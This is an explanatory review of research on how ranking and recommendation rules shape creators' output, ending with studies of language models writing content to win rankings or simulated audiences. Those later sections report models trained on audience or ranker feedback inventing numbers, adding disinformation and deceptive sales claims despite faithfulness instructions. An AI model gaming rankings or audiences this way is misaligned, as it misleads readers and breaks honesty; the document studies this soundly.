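It can't get much worse than this under the assumptions of *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023). The platform knows how relevant each item is to each user, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shows each user the *K* most relevant ones. The user picks the item with the highest sum of relevance and a random term, which stands for things like mood. Creators earn in proportion to the satisfaction of the users who pick them. If *r* is the size of the random term,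 then

best possible value / actual value < 1 + 1/*c*

*c* = (*b* + 1) log(*b* + *K*) / [(*b* + *K*) (log(*b* + *K*) − log *K*)], with *b* = *e*^(1/*r*) − 1

Since *c* is never below 1, users always get more than half of the best possible value. The guarantee improves if the platform shows more items, because users can then choose one that suits them in ways the platform didn't predict. With five items, they get at least 54% if *r* is 0.1 and 66% if it is 0.5.

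A similar guarantee holds even if creators never reach an equilibrium, as long as they learn well enough that, in the long run, no single fixed choice would have done noticeably better for them on average. In simulations with MovieLens data, users did much better than the guarantee. At the best rate of experimentation, they lost about 9% of the possible value with five creators and 2% with a hundred. Creators still made more drama, the most popular genre, than was ideal.

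The guarantee depends heavily on what creators are paid for. Suppose 60 casual users value any video at 0.1, or slightly less if it is specialized, and 40 keen users value a specialized video at 1 and anything else at 0. The platform shows one video to each user, who watches it regardless. Only one of the two creators can make specialized videos. If creators are paid for views, that creator earns 40 by serving the keen users but 50 by making the same generic videos as the other creator, so the keen users get nothing they value. Total value is then 6 instead of 46. If creators are paid for satisfaction, the specialist serves the keen users, because that earns 40 and generic videos earn only 3. The less the casual users value videos, the closer the ratio of actual to possible value gets to zero under payment for views, so there is no general limit on the loss when creators seek exposure.

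In Yao and colleagues' model, engagement is the value users get from a video, so this result supports rewarding true value, although they present it as a defense of rewarding engagement over exposure. They leave open what happens when rewards and users' value are correlated but not the same, as they are on real platforms.

### Better matches, fewer videos

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, keep each creator's subject and quality fixed and let them choose only how much to make. Four of the paper's authors work at Meta. If creator *i* makes *x*ᵢ videos, and a user's preference for that creator is *w*ᵢ, the creator gets this share of the user's traffic:

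*x*ᵢ exp(*m* *w*ᵢ) / Σₖ *x*ₖ exp(*m* *w*ₖ)

The creator then subtracts the cost of making the videos. The parameter *m* is the precision of the matching, so a low *m* means a lot of exploration, like a high temperature in the exposure game. Yao and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium if each extra video costs at least as much as the one before.

Suppose two creators compete for 1,000 views from identical users, whose preference is 1 for the first creator and 0.5 for the second. Each video costs as much to make as 10 views are worth. Each creator then makes 100 × (first creator's share of views) × (second creator's share of views) videos.

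| Precision *m* | Shares of views | Average preference for the videos users see | Videos made in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 0.75 | 50 |
| 4 | 88% and 12% | 0.94 | 21 |
| 8 | 98% and 2% | 0.99 | 3.5 |

More precise matching gives users content closer to their preferences, but it can lead creators to produce less. When the feed strongly favors one of two creators, an extra video from either barely changes who gets the views, so neither has much reason to make one. Yao and colleagues prove that with one type of user and any number of creators, user satisfaction always rises with precision, while total output falls once precision passes some level. Simulations with 200 creators and 1,000 users of varied tastes showed the same pattern.

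The measure of satisfaction counts only how well videos match, so users with 3.5 videos to watch score higher than users with 50. A platform that optimized for this measure alone could run short of content without the measure showing it. The opposite extreme, *m* = 0, is also unattractive, because creators post in large volumes and views go to whoever posts most. When Yao and colleagues searched for a compromise between satisfaction and volume, the best settings used more exploration for users who like many creators and less for picky ones.

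Field experiments support the idea that creators make more when they get more attention, but the response was much smaller than the model predicts. Small creators on the Asian short-video platform made only 6% more videos when their exposure more than tripled. In the simulations, where costs rise with output to the power 1.5, the same increase in exposure would lead a small creator to make about 137% more. Two weeks may have been too short for creators to adjust fully, but the gap is so large that the model is better used to predict the direction of an effect than its size. The paper also reports that Instagram creators with more views post more, but it leaves out the details because of a nondisclosure agreement, and the correlation alone doesn't show which causes which.

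Exploration therefore raises output in the creation-volume game but makes content more alike in the exposure game. The first model fixes what creators make and the second fixes how much they make, so neither can predict whether exploring more would give a platform more, and more varied, content.

### Creators who never settle

Most of these predictions describe an equilibrium, and creators may not reach one. In the model with genre and quality, no equilibrium has every creator sticking to a single item. If two creators are tied for a user, either can win that user by making a slightly better video, and the other then improves too. Once a better video would cost more than the user is worth, one creator gives up, the other can lower quality, and the cycle repeats. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore study equilibria in which creators choose at random from a range of items.

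Whether simpler models settle into an equilibrium depends on the ranking rule. Acharya and colleagues simulated 360 games based on MovieLens data, in which creators took turns switching to their best option. At a temperature of 0.1, all 360 games reached an equilibrium when every creator had some chance of being shown. Only 147 did when the platform first cut the list to the ten best matches for each user, which is closer to how real feeds work. Xu and colleagues generated 20 million random games of choosing topics and found only one without an equilibrium. This suggests that equilibria usually exist in such games, but creators still have to find them, and random games may not resemble a real platform.

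Work on search engines gives more reason for doubt. *The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) reports that ranking pages by estimated relevance alone often fails to produce a stable outcome, and proposes other ranking rules under which publishers' learning does converge. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) proves that an equilibrium may not exist when one page competes for several queries, even if publishers know exactly how the ranking works. A creator who wants to reach several audiences with one video is in much the same position.

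Few studies test real creators. These studies use MovieLens data for real users' tastes but simulate the creators, and Hron and colleagues point out that academics rarely get access to the platforms. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which better recommendations favored moderately popular titles, whereas earlier work had expected hits and niche titles to gain. The experiment tested what people watch but didn't test what studios then decide to make.

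The closest evidence on creators comes from experiments and rule changes that weren't designed to test these models. Kenyan writers paid per click moved into politics, the most popular subject, while writers paid a flat rate moved out of it. German YouTubers who could show more ads chose less crowded subjects. Both findings fit the idea that creators weigh the size of an audience against the competition for it, but neither study tests what happens to variety when a platform explores more.

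Creators may also use a simpler rule than any of these models assume. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) notes that publishers competing to rank first for a search query copied pages that had ranked highly before. If creators on a video platform do the same, a newcomer will choose the crowded topic A even when topic B would bring more views.

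## When does rewarding engagement lower quality?

In the games so far, creators choose a subject, a quality or a volume, but they can't win viewers by making a video worse. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier add that option in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), using a game much like the one about genre and quality. They find that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than showing them videos at random.

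### Quality, tricks and the option to leave

Each creator makes one video and chooses two numbers. Quality, *q*, is effort that makes the video better for viewers, such as checking facts. Tricks, *g*, are effort that makes it more engaging but worse for viewers, such as offensive wording. This is a harsher form of gaming than the kind that merely adds nothing to true value. Immorlica and colleagues prove some results for general functions and others for a linear version:

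engagement = *q* + *g*

value to the viewer = *q* − *g*/*t* + *α*

cost to the creator = *q* + *γg*

Here *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and *α* is how much better a video made with no effort is than leaving. The effort tricks take, *γ*, is at least 0 and below 1, so gaining engagement through tricks always takes less effort than gaining it through quality. Quality differs from true value, because a well-made video with enough tricks has negative value for the viewer.

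All creators choose at the same time. Then a viewer arrives, and the platform rules out any video whose value to that viewer is below zero, since the viewer would rather leave than watch it. The platform shows the most engaging of the remaining videos, and its creator earns 1. Creators incur their costs whether or not their video is shown.

### Free tricks and identical viewers

Suppose Ana and Tom compete for viewers who all have *t* = 1 and *α* = 1, and tricks take no effort to add. A video is worth 1 + *q* − *g* to a viewer. A video with *q* = 0 can include one unit of tricks before the viewer leaves, and each unit of quality allows one more. Both creators add tricks up to this limit, *g* = 1 + *q*, because tricks take no effort and the more engaging video wins. The viewer's gain is therefore zero, however good the video is.

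That leaves Ana and Tom competing on quality. As in the game about genre and quality, neither can stick to a single choice. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A creator who picks 0.4 has a 40% chance of winning and spends 0.4, so the expected profit is zero, as it is for every other choice. The better of the two videos has an average quality of 2/3.

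The table shows averages for the video that the viewer ends up watching, worked out from the equilibrium formulas of Immorlica and colleagues.

| What the platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, tricks free (*γ* = 0) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, *γ* = 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Engagement, *γ* = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
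| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under engagement ranking, quality and tricks rise together, because viewers tolerate more tricks only if the video is better. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds in every equilibrium when viewers are identical and tricks cost something. They conclude that even very good videos will have bait titles.

More surprisingly, the average quality that viewers get falls from 0.67 to 0.14 as the cost of tricks rises from 0 to 0.5. No creator will spend more than 1, because that is all a win is worth. When tricks are free, all of that can go into quality. At a cost of 0.5, a creator who makes a video of quality 1/3 adds 4/3 units of tricks, which cost 2/3, and has nothing left to spend. The proof covers the linear version with identical viewers and any number of creators, as long as *α* isn't too low. Immorlica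 and colleagues take the result as an argument for publishing ranking rules, as Twitter did in 2023, because creators then waste less effort working out how to game them.

This argument depends on judging a platform by quality alone. In the table, viewers do slightly better when tricks are harder to produce, because the average amount of tricks falls by more than the average quality. A platform that cared about true value would want tricks to be hard to produce in this example, even though the videos would be lower quality.

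Random recommendation gives viewers a value of 1, while engagement ranking gives them almost nothing. When the platform ignores both quality and tricks, creators have no reason to spend effort on either, and viewers get the full value of a video made without effort. If viewers are identical, random recommendation always gives them more value than engagement ranking when *α* is above zero, and both methods give them nothing otherwise. In a second version of the model, with two types of viewers, engagement ranking can give viewers more value than random recommendation if the types are similar.

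The case for choosing videos at random is weaker in practice than in the model, where the number of creators is fixed and each posts one video. If anyone could post a thousand effortless videos, a random feed would probably fill with spam. The result is therefore better evidence of how much competition for engagement can harm viewers than of any merit in a random feed.

### Strict and tolerant viewers

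In the table, ranking by engagement produces more engagement than ranking by quality, and it never produces less when viewers are identical. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it can produce less engagement when viewers differ in how much they tolerate tricks.

Suppose half of viewers are strict and tolerate almost no tricks (*t* is almost 0), while the other half are more tolerant (*t* = 0.5). Tricks take no effort, and *α* is still 1. A video with more than a tiny amount of tricks loses all the strict viewers, so each creator has to choose which group to aim for. In equilibrium, each creator aims for each group half of the time. Videos for strict viewers have almost no tricks and a quality between 0 and 0.5. Videos for tolerant viewers have at least 0.5 units of tricks and a quality between 0 and 0.25.

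Creators put in less effort than before because a better video mostly wins them only half of the audience. A quarter of the time, both creators aim at tolerant viewers, and strict viewers find nothing to watch. Average engagement is 0.41. If the platform ranked by quality, nobody would use tricks, both creators would compete for every viewer, and average engagement would be 0.67. Engagement ranking would give the best results on any fixed set of videos, but it leads creators to make a worse set.

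If the tolerant viewers have a tolerance *t* above about 1.1, they accept so many tricks that engagement ranking produces more engagement after all. The formal proof uses many viewer types, with tolerances spread from almost 0 to about 1.7.

Mixed audiences also weaken the finding that quality and tricks rise together. Immorlica and colleagues show that it still holds among videos aimed at the same type of viewer but can fail across the whole platform. It fails in this example, where videos with more tricks have an average quality of 0.125 and those with almost none have 0.25. On a platform with varied viewers, videos with more tricks could therefore be worse on average, as most people would expect.

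Varied audiences can also make quality much worse. When tricks are free and there are *N* types of viewers whose tolerances are far enough apart, the average quality viewers get can be 1/*N* or lower, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking.

### Anger and favorites on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in survey data from Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, had asked users in February 2023 about the top ten tweets in their ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. To measure tricks, Immorlica and colleagues used readers' ratings of how angry a tweet's author seemed, from 0 to 4. To measure quality, they used the tweet's number of favorites, an older name for likes. They calculated rank correlations, which run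 from −1 to 1:

| | All tweets | Political tweets | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All of these correlations except the last are statistically significant, but they are small. Even a correlation of 0.131 means anger accounts for less than 2% of the variation in tweets' rank by favorites. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that the correlations may be weak because people use the anger scale differently.

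A bigger problem is that favorites are a form of engagement, and in the model, engagement rises with both quality and tricks. If anger attracts favorites, the correlation will be positive whether or not angry tweets are any better.

Research on news links gives reason to doubt that favorites measure quality, so the Twitter test is weak support for the theorem. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) examined more than 10 million posts with links to news sites, taken from seven platforms in January 2024. They rated the sites by combining the judgments of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. Among posts by the same user, links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and reshares than links to the highest-quality ones.

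In Serra-Garcia's experiment, freelancers offered a bonus for clicks replaced some of the facts with material of their own, so quality fell as attention-seeking rose. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the experiment compared different rewards and the theorem compares items made under the same reward. But it suggests that creators with limited space or time may replace facts with attention-seeking tricks.

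### Finding out too late

Viewers in the model know what a video is worth before they watch it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Clickbait works because real viewers don't find out until the video has started, as happened with Tom's video about ruining your bike.

The assumption matters because creators in the model invest in quality under engagement ranking only to avoid losing viewers. If viewers accepted every video and tricks took no effort, creators would keep adding tricks and never invest in quality. For clickbait, Immorlica and colleagues suggest another reading, in which a viewer who gets a bad video quits the platform. But people probably decide whether to quit based on the whole feed, so each creator would suffer little of the damage from their own tricks.

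Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, make judging quality costly. Viewers can either pay to pick out good items or watch whatever comes, and creators earn the same for every view. High quality can survive only if

*mσ*(1 − *σ*)(*b*_H − *b*_L) > *c*_A

where *m* is the number of items, *σ* is the share of them that each viewer has time for, *b*_H − *b*_L is how much more a good item is worth than a poor one, and *c*_A is the cost of being selective.

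With 20 items, time for half of them, a difference in value of 1 and a cost of 10, the left side is 5 and good content disappears. Paying creators more per view doesn't help, because poor items earn the higher rate too. With a difference of 3 and a cost of 2, the left side is 15, and in one such case with 100 viewers, the model settles with 93% of creators making good items while only about 4% of viewers are selective. A few selective viewers can therefore support a lot of good content if the cost of telling good from bad is low enough.

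Chujyo and colleagues don't include a ranking algorithm in their model. They suggest that better search, labels or recommendations could make it easier to be selective. Misleading titles presumably make it harder.

### A quality score with errors

Ranking by quality does well in these comparisons partly because the platform can observe *q* perfectly. No real platform can, and Immorlica and colleagues call this benchmark idealized. They suggest that a platform could approximate it by asking some users about quality. *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, from Tech Policy Press, describes surveys about individual posts as an already known remedy in the industry.

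A rough measure of quality may be good enough. Suppose that in the example with identical viewers, the platform picks the better video half the time and picks at random otherwise. A creator gains only half as much from a better video, so the qualities that Ana and Tom choose range from 0 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1, and the average quality that viewers get drops from 0.67 to 0.29. Engagement ranking with free tricks also gives an average quality of 0.67, but viewers get a value of 0 there, compared with 1.29 under the rough measure, because the rough measure gives nobody a reason to use tricks.

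This calculation assumes the errors are random. If creators can influence them, for example by begging for good ratings, the survey score rewards tricks too.

### Engagement and what people want

Immorlica and colleagues assume that tricks harm viewers, but some of what looks like a trick may be something people want. Integrity Institute's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that, in platform experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the platform and are more likely to keep coming back than people with chronological feeds. In the Twitter survey, Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown, and tweets from the ranked feed scored slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations. Mosleh and colleagues found that low-quality links got extra engagement even on platforms without ranking algorithms, so users' own preferences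 may explain the extra engagement.

Attention can also motivate better work. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model creators who put in more effort when more people watch. An ad-funded platform then does best by showing some viewers content that is worth less to them than their time, because the extra exposure leads its creator to make something better for everyone. In the model of Immorlica and colleagues, viewers turn down any such item. More importantly, creators in the newer model have no way to attract attention without improving their work, so rewarding attention can only raise quality. Where they do have one, the effect on quality depends largely on how easily they can use it to get the same attention.

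Engagement is a worse guide to what people want to see when the content is political. Although users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Its tweets also expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that news feeds arranged by young adults resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than a random order did. Northwestern University (2026) reported an experiment on Bluesky in which people whose feed limited extreme content saw fewer toxic posts and, after an election, said they enjoyed the platform more than people with an engagement-based feed did.

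Hostile posts can raise engagement without making people better off. In a 2022 experiment described in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, a browser extension hid toxic posts for six weeks from some of 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube. Those users spent about 9% less time on Facebook. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, toxic posts made readers 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts again, and the answers suggested that only some toxic posts left readers worse off.

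These studies, like platforms' own comparisons of feeds, measure how people react to posts that already exist or that creators made for a different feed. Milli and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't capture changes in what creators produce. So higher retention under engagement ranking doesn't rule out the losses in the model.

How a platform earns money may affect whether it loses by promoting harmful but engaging content. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, argue that an ad-funded platform can profit from harmful content that keeps people online. If the platform charges for subscriptions instead, harmful content makes people less willing to pay, so the platform has no incentive to promote it unless people use the platform mainly because others do.

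Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, found a similar split at a European newspaper that sells both ads and subscriptions. They followed its registered readers for 40 weeks and used changes in the supply of polarizing articles, which take a political side or use us-versus-them language, to estimate the articles' effect. Increasing the supply led readers to spend more time on the site but not to subscribe more often. Around a national election, the articles reduced new subscriptions and increased cancellations among readers in the country that was voting, relative to readers in a neighboring country that wasn't.

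The size of the subscription effect is hard to believe. Yan and Miller estimate that during the election, one extra click on an emotionally polarizing article lowered a reader's weekly chance of subscribing by 1.6 percentage points, but the average chance was only 0.63%. The estimate can't hold for a typical reader, though its direction is more credible. The newspaper's editors planned coverage by newsworthiness instead of page views, so the study shows how readers respond to polarizing articles but not what writers would produce if they competed for clicks.

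## What happens when language models write the content?

A language model can try more titles and drafts than a person can, because it can rewrite a page after every new ranking at almost no cost. A developer can also train the model on the drafts that ranked well. Most of the evidence on how this affects content comes from simulations, which developed from contests that researchers held among students.

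### Copying the winner

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, had 52 students compete for first place in search results. In each game, usually five students wrote texts of up to 150 words for one search query, over eight rounds. After every round, they saw everyone's texts in ranked order and could revise their own. High places earned them course credit, but they didn't know how the ranker worked.

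Over time, students who lost made their texts more like the winning ones, even on features they could not have known the ranker used, such as the proportion of common words like "the". When a winner lost first place, a prediction model correctly picked the successor about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for guessing. The model only compared each text with its earlier version and with the last winner, and used no information about the ranker.

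Raifer and colleagues also explain why copying makes sense for an author who knows so little. Suppose texts differ on one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and the ranker's score rises up to some best value and then falls. An author at 0.3 who loses to one at 0.6 can conclude the best value is above 0.3. Moving lower can't win, and jumping past 0.6 takes more effort, so the author limits possible regret by moving toward 0.6. The winner has no reason to move. The real ranker was more complicated, but the students behaved much as this theory predicts.

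Language models seem to copy even more than students do. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with small open models, mainly Llama and Gemma, and told each one to act as a particular person, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. The models' texts were more alike than those in a comparable student contest. In games among five Gemma authors, the number of different texts fell to about two and a half. Some of this similarity comes from using the same model for every author in a game.

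Annotators accepted the models' winning texts more often than the students', although a text only had to avoid spam and excessive search terms to pass. When told not to copy, Llama wrote more varied texts, but they were slightly less relevant and lower in quality, so copying may have spread some of what made the best texts relevant. How the contests developed depended heavily on the model and only a little on the ranker. If this holds outside the simulator, a platform may have less influence over copying than the companies whose models its creators use.

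### Training on a ranker's choices

The models in these contests learned only from their prompts, which listed recent texts and their ranks. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained them as well, using a method they call reinforcement learning from ranker feedback. The ranker orders several texts for the same query, and the top and bottom ones form a training pair. A technique called direct preference optimization then adjusts the model to reduce

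loss = −log *σ*(*b* × [log(*π*(top) / *π*₀(top)) − log(*π*(bottom) / *π*₀(bottom))])

Here *π* is the probability that the model writes a given text, *π*₀ is the same probability before training, *b* is a constant, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the bottom text to the top one. The method needs no access to the ranker's scores or code.

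Mordo and colleagues produced the pairs in two ways. In one, a model wrote five versions of a text for each of 450 queries, without competition. In the other, five copies of the model competed over each query for 30 rounds. The table shows how often a trained author then came first against four untrained rivals built on various models, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

| Model and source of training pairs | Trained author wins | Best untrained rival wins |
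|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no competition | 29% | 20% |
| Mistral, simulated contests | 60% | 11% |
| Gemma, simulated contests | 34% | 19% |
| Qwen, simulated contests | 33% | 18% |
| Llama, simulated contests | 24% | 24% |

Mistral had been the weakest of the four models before training. Mordo and colleagues conclude from its two results that an author has to learn how rivals behave as well as what ranks highly. But a contest produces up to 30 pairs per query instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from more data.

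A creator may be able to practice on a ranker other than the platform's own. A Mistral model trained as an author with one ranker won 44% to 58% of rounds under three others, but an author trained with a different ranker won only 27% to 29%. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, found that a language model is better at raising a text's rank if the ranker uses the same model. They also cite evidence that rankers based on language models favor text written by language models, which would put pressure on human writers to use them.

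Training on rankings didn't make the texts less faithful to their originals. In most rounds, the original supported a larger share of the trained Mistral author's sentences than of its untrained rival's. The trained author's lead had also shrunk by round 30, as the others improved and all the texts became more alike.

### Winning over simulated audiences

A ranker at least compares a text with a query, whereas El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to please an audience. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They always instructed the model to stay faithful to its source. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters. One example in the paper is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

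The model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 sources per task. Each character then chose which product to buy, candidate to vote for or post to like. El and Zou trained the model on these results in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, it learned to reproduce the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict what each character had thought of the two messages. Each training run took an hour or two on one graphics processor.

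The trained and untrained models then competed on 1,024 new sources. After text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of comparisons for sales pitches, 53.0% for speeches and 57.5% for posts. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of bad behavior, with these results for text feedback:

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Relative change | Llama before | Llama after | Relative change |
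|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or unfair sales practices | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Populist language in a speech | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Disinformation in a speech | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in a post | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |
| Disinformation in a post | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

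The 188.6% rise means about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained disinformation, up from 17. Disinformation here means any number that wasn't in the source. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the toll at 80. Llama's posts became more popular but contained less disinformation, so the two don't always rise together.

Some of the comparisons in the paper's summary are misleading. The summary pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language. The gain in votes comes from Llama, but both increases come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, when Qwen's gain in votes was 2.4 points.

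Invented numbers can explain only a small part of the success. The share of Qwen's posts that contained an invented number rose by 3.1 percentage points. Even if these extra posts had all been certain to win instead of having an even chance, they would have added only 1.6 points to the win rate, which rose by 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation explains at most 0.2 points of a 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as a livelier style or exaggeration too mild for the checker to flag. A developer might therefore be able to remove the invented numbers and keep most of the gain, though El and Zou didn't test this.

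They also didn't compare their models with one trained on randomly chosen messages, which would have shown how much of the change comes from the audience's choices. This comparison would have been useful for Qwen's sales pitches, whose success hardly changed after rejection fine-tuning, while the share with deceptive or unfair practices rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. That is a difference of about five pitches, so it could be partly chance. It could also be partly a side effect of any further training.

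The audience couldn't check anything either, because the characters saw the two messages but not the source. An invented detail could therefore win votes but never lose them. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognize and punish fabrications. When they described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography, sales deception still rose by an average of 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

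People preferred the trained model's writing in a small experiment. Thirty-eight participants compared pairs of product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and they chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats these choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them. The result supports the simulation as a guide to what persuades people, but the experiment didn't test whether the extra deception would work on them.

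The checker also adds uncertainty. On samples of 20 messages, it agreed with human judgment 18 times for each of four behaviors and 16 times for encouragement of unsafe acts. That error rate is high for behaviors that appear in 1% to 8% of messages, but many of the errors should cancel out because the same checker judged both versions of each model. The best-supported conclusion is that training a model to win over an audience can make it less careful with facts, even when it is instructed to be faithful. How often this would happen with stronger models or real audiences is unknown.

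### Twenty rounds against one ranker

El and Zou trained one writer at a time. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, let a whole collection of pages adapt to the same ranker. They took 20 queries in each of six domains, with five to ten pages per query, and ran 20 rounds. Each round has up to four stages, which they call rank, discriminate, rewrite and evaluate:

1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the pages for each query five times, seeing them in a different order each time, and the simulation averages the results.
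2. A statistical model compares the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 features, such as length and number of headings. The average values of the winners on the five most telling features become the winning profile.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini rewrites about 29% of the other pages to bring them closer to this profile. Its instructions are to keep the facts and invent nothing.
4. At the start and after every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rates each page from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

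Pages move toward the profile because the simulation pushes them there. Gao and colleagues measured the rank correlation between closeness to the profile and quality to see whether closeness would remain a sign of quality. A correlation of 1 would mean that closer pages are always better, and 0 would mean that closeness gives no information about quality.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
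|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in every domain, by an average of 0.068. Most of the drop came in the first five rounds, when the average correlation went from 0.12 to 0.07, and it ended at 0.05. Quality hardly changed in most domains. It rose in retail and fell noticeably only for books and, to a lesser extent, web pages.

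This is a small but direct example of proxy drift. A mediocre page can copy the length and layout of winning pages without its quality changing. Once many pages do this, length and layout become less useful for identifying good pages. A platform that monitored only average quality would miss this change.

Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen targets, to test whether any rewriting would have the same effect. With random targets, the correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news. When pages followed the winners, it changed by −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104. This supports their view that following the winners caused most of the fall. The debate result adds little support, because the correlation started at only 0.009 in the control and had almost no room to fall.

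The measurements are also noisy, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In another debate run, which rewrote pages at nearly the same average rate, the correlation before any page had changed was 0.050 instead of 0.104. That gap is almost as large as the average effect. Still, a fall in all six domains would happen by chance only once in 64 times if each domain were equally likely to go up or down.

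Gao and colleagues had another Anthropic model check 3,472 rewrites, and 3.4% contained something invented. They note that this rate didn't grow over time, but inventions can still accumulate in a page. A page that never wins is rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carries a 3.4% risk, about 18% of such pages would end up with at least one invention. Some instructions may have encouraged the model to invent material. For example, when the profile called for more quotations, the rewriting model had to add quotations from experts while also following a rule against inventing any.

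Unlike the texts in the ranking contests, these pages didn't become much more alike. Average similarity between pages for the same query changed by no more than 0.014 in any domain. This is probably because authors in the contests could read the winning texts and borrow from them, while the rewriting model in CHASE received only targets for features such as length. How much variety a platform loses may therefore depend on whether creators can see the winning content or only learn its general characteristics.

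The simulation also leaves out much of what limits creators in practice. No page has an author who cares about the subject or about keeping readers' trust, and the ranker never retrains. The quality ratings come from a model whose scores correlated at 0.58 with those of human annotators on a sample of 60 pages. The 25 features can't capture everything that makes a page rank well, so the winning profile is only a rough picture of what the ranker rewards.

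### Competing for citations in AI answers

AI search systems such as Perplexity write an answer and cite a few sources, so publishers compete for citations instead of places in a list. A high rank still seems to help a page get cited. When the ranker in CHASE also wrote answers, the cited page had ranked above the uncited one in about 85% of comparisons.

There is one important difference, which Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, analyze with game theory. In ordinary search, publishers try to match a fixed query. An AI answer is made partly from the publishers' own pages, so it changes when they do. In the model, every page, question and answer is a point in space, and points that are closer together are more relevant to each other:

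answer = *α* × (average of the *k* pages closest to the question) + (1 − *α*) × *z*

payoff = share of citations − *λ* × (distance from the publisher's original page)

Here *z* is what the system would answer without any sources, *α* is how much it relies on sources, and *λ* is how much publishers mind changing their pages. Pages closer to the answer get more citations.

In an invented example, three pages lie on a line at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the model's answer is their average, 0.53. The system cites only the page closest to the answer, which is the one at 0.5. If the publisher at 0.9 moves to 0.53 to win the citation, the answer shifts to 0.41, and the page at 0.5 is still closest. To win, the publisher has to move below 0.5, for example to 0.45. The losing publishers then have a reason to move too, and each move shifts the answer again.

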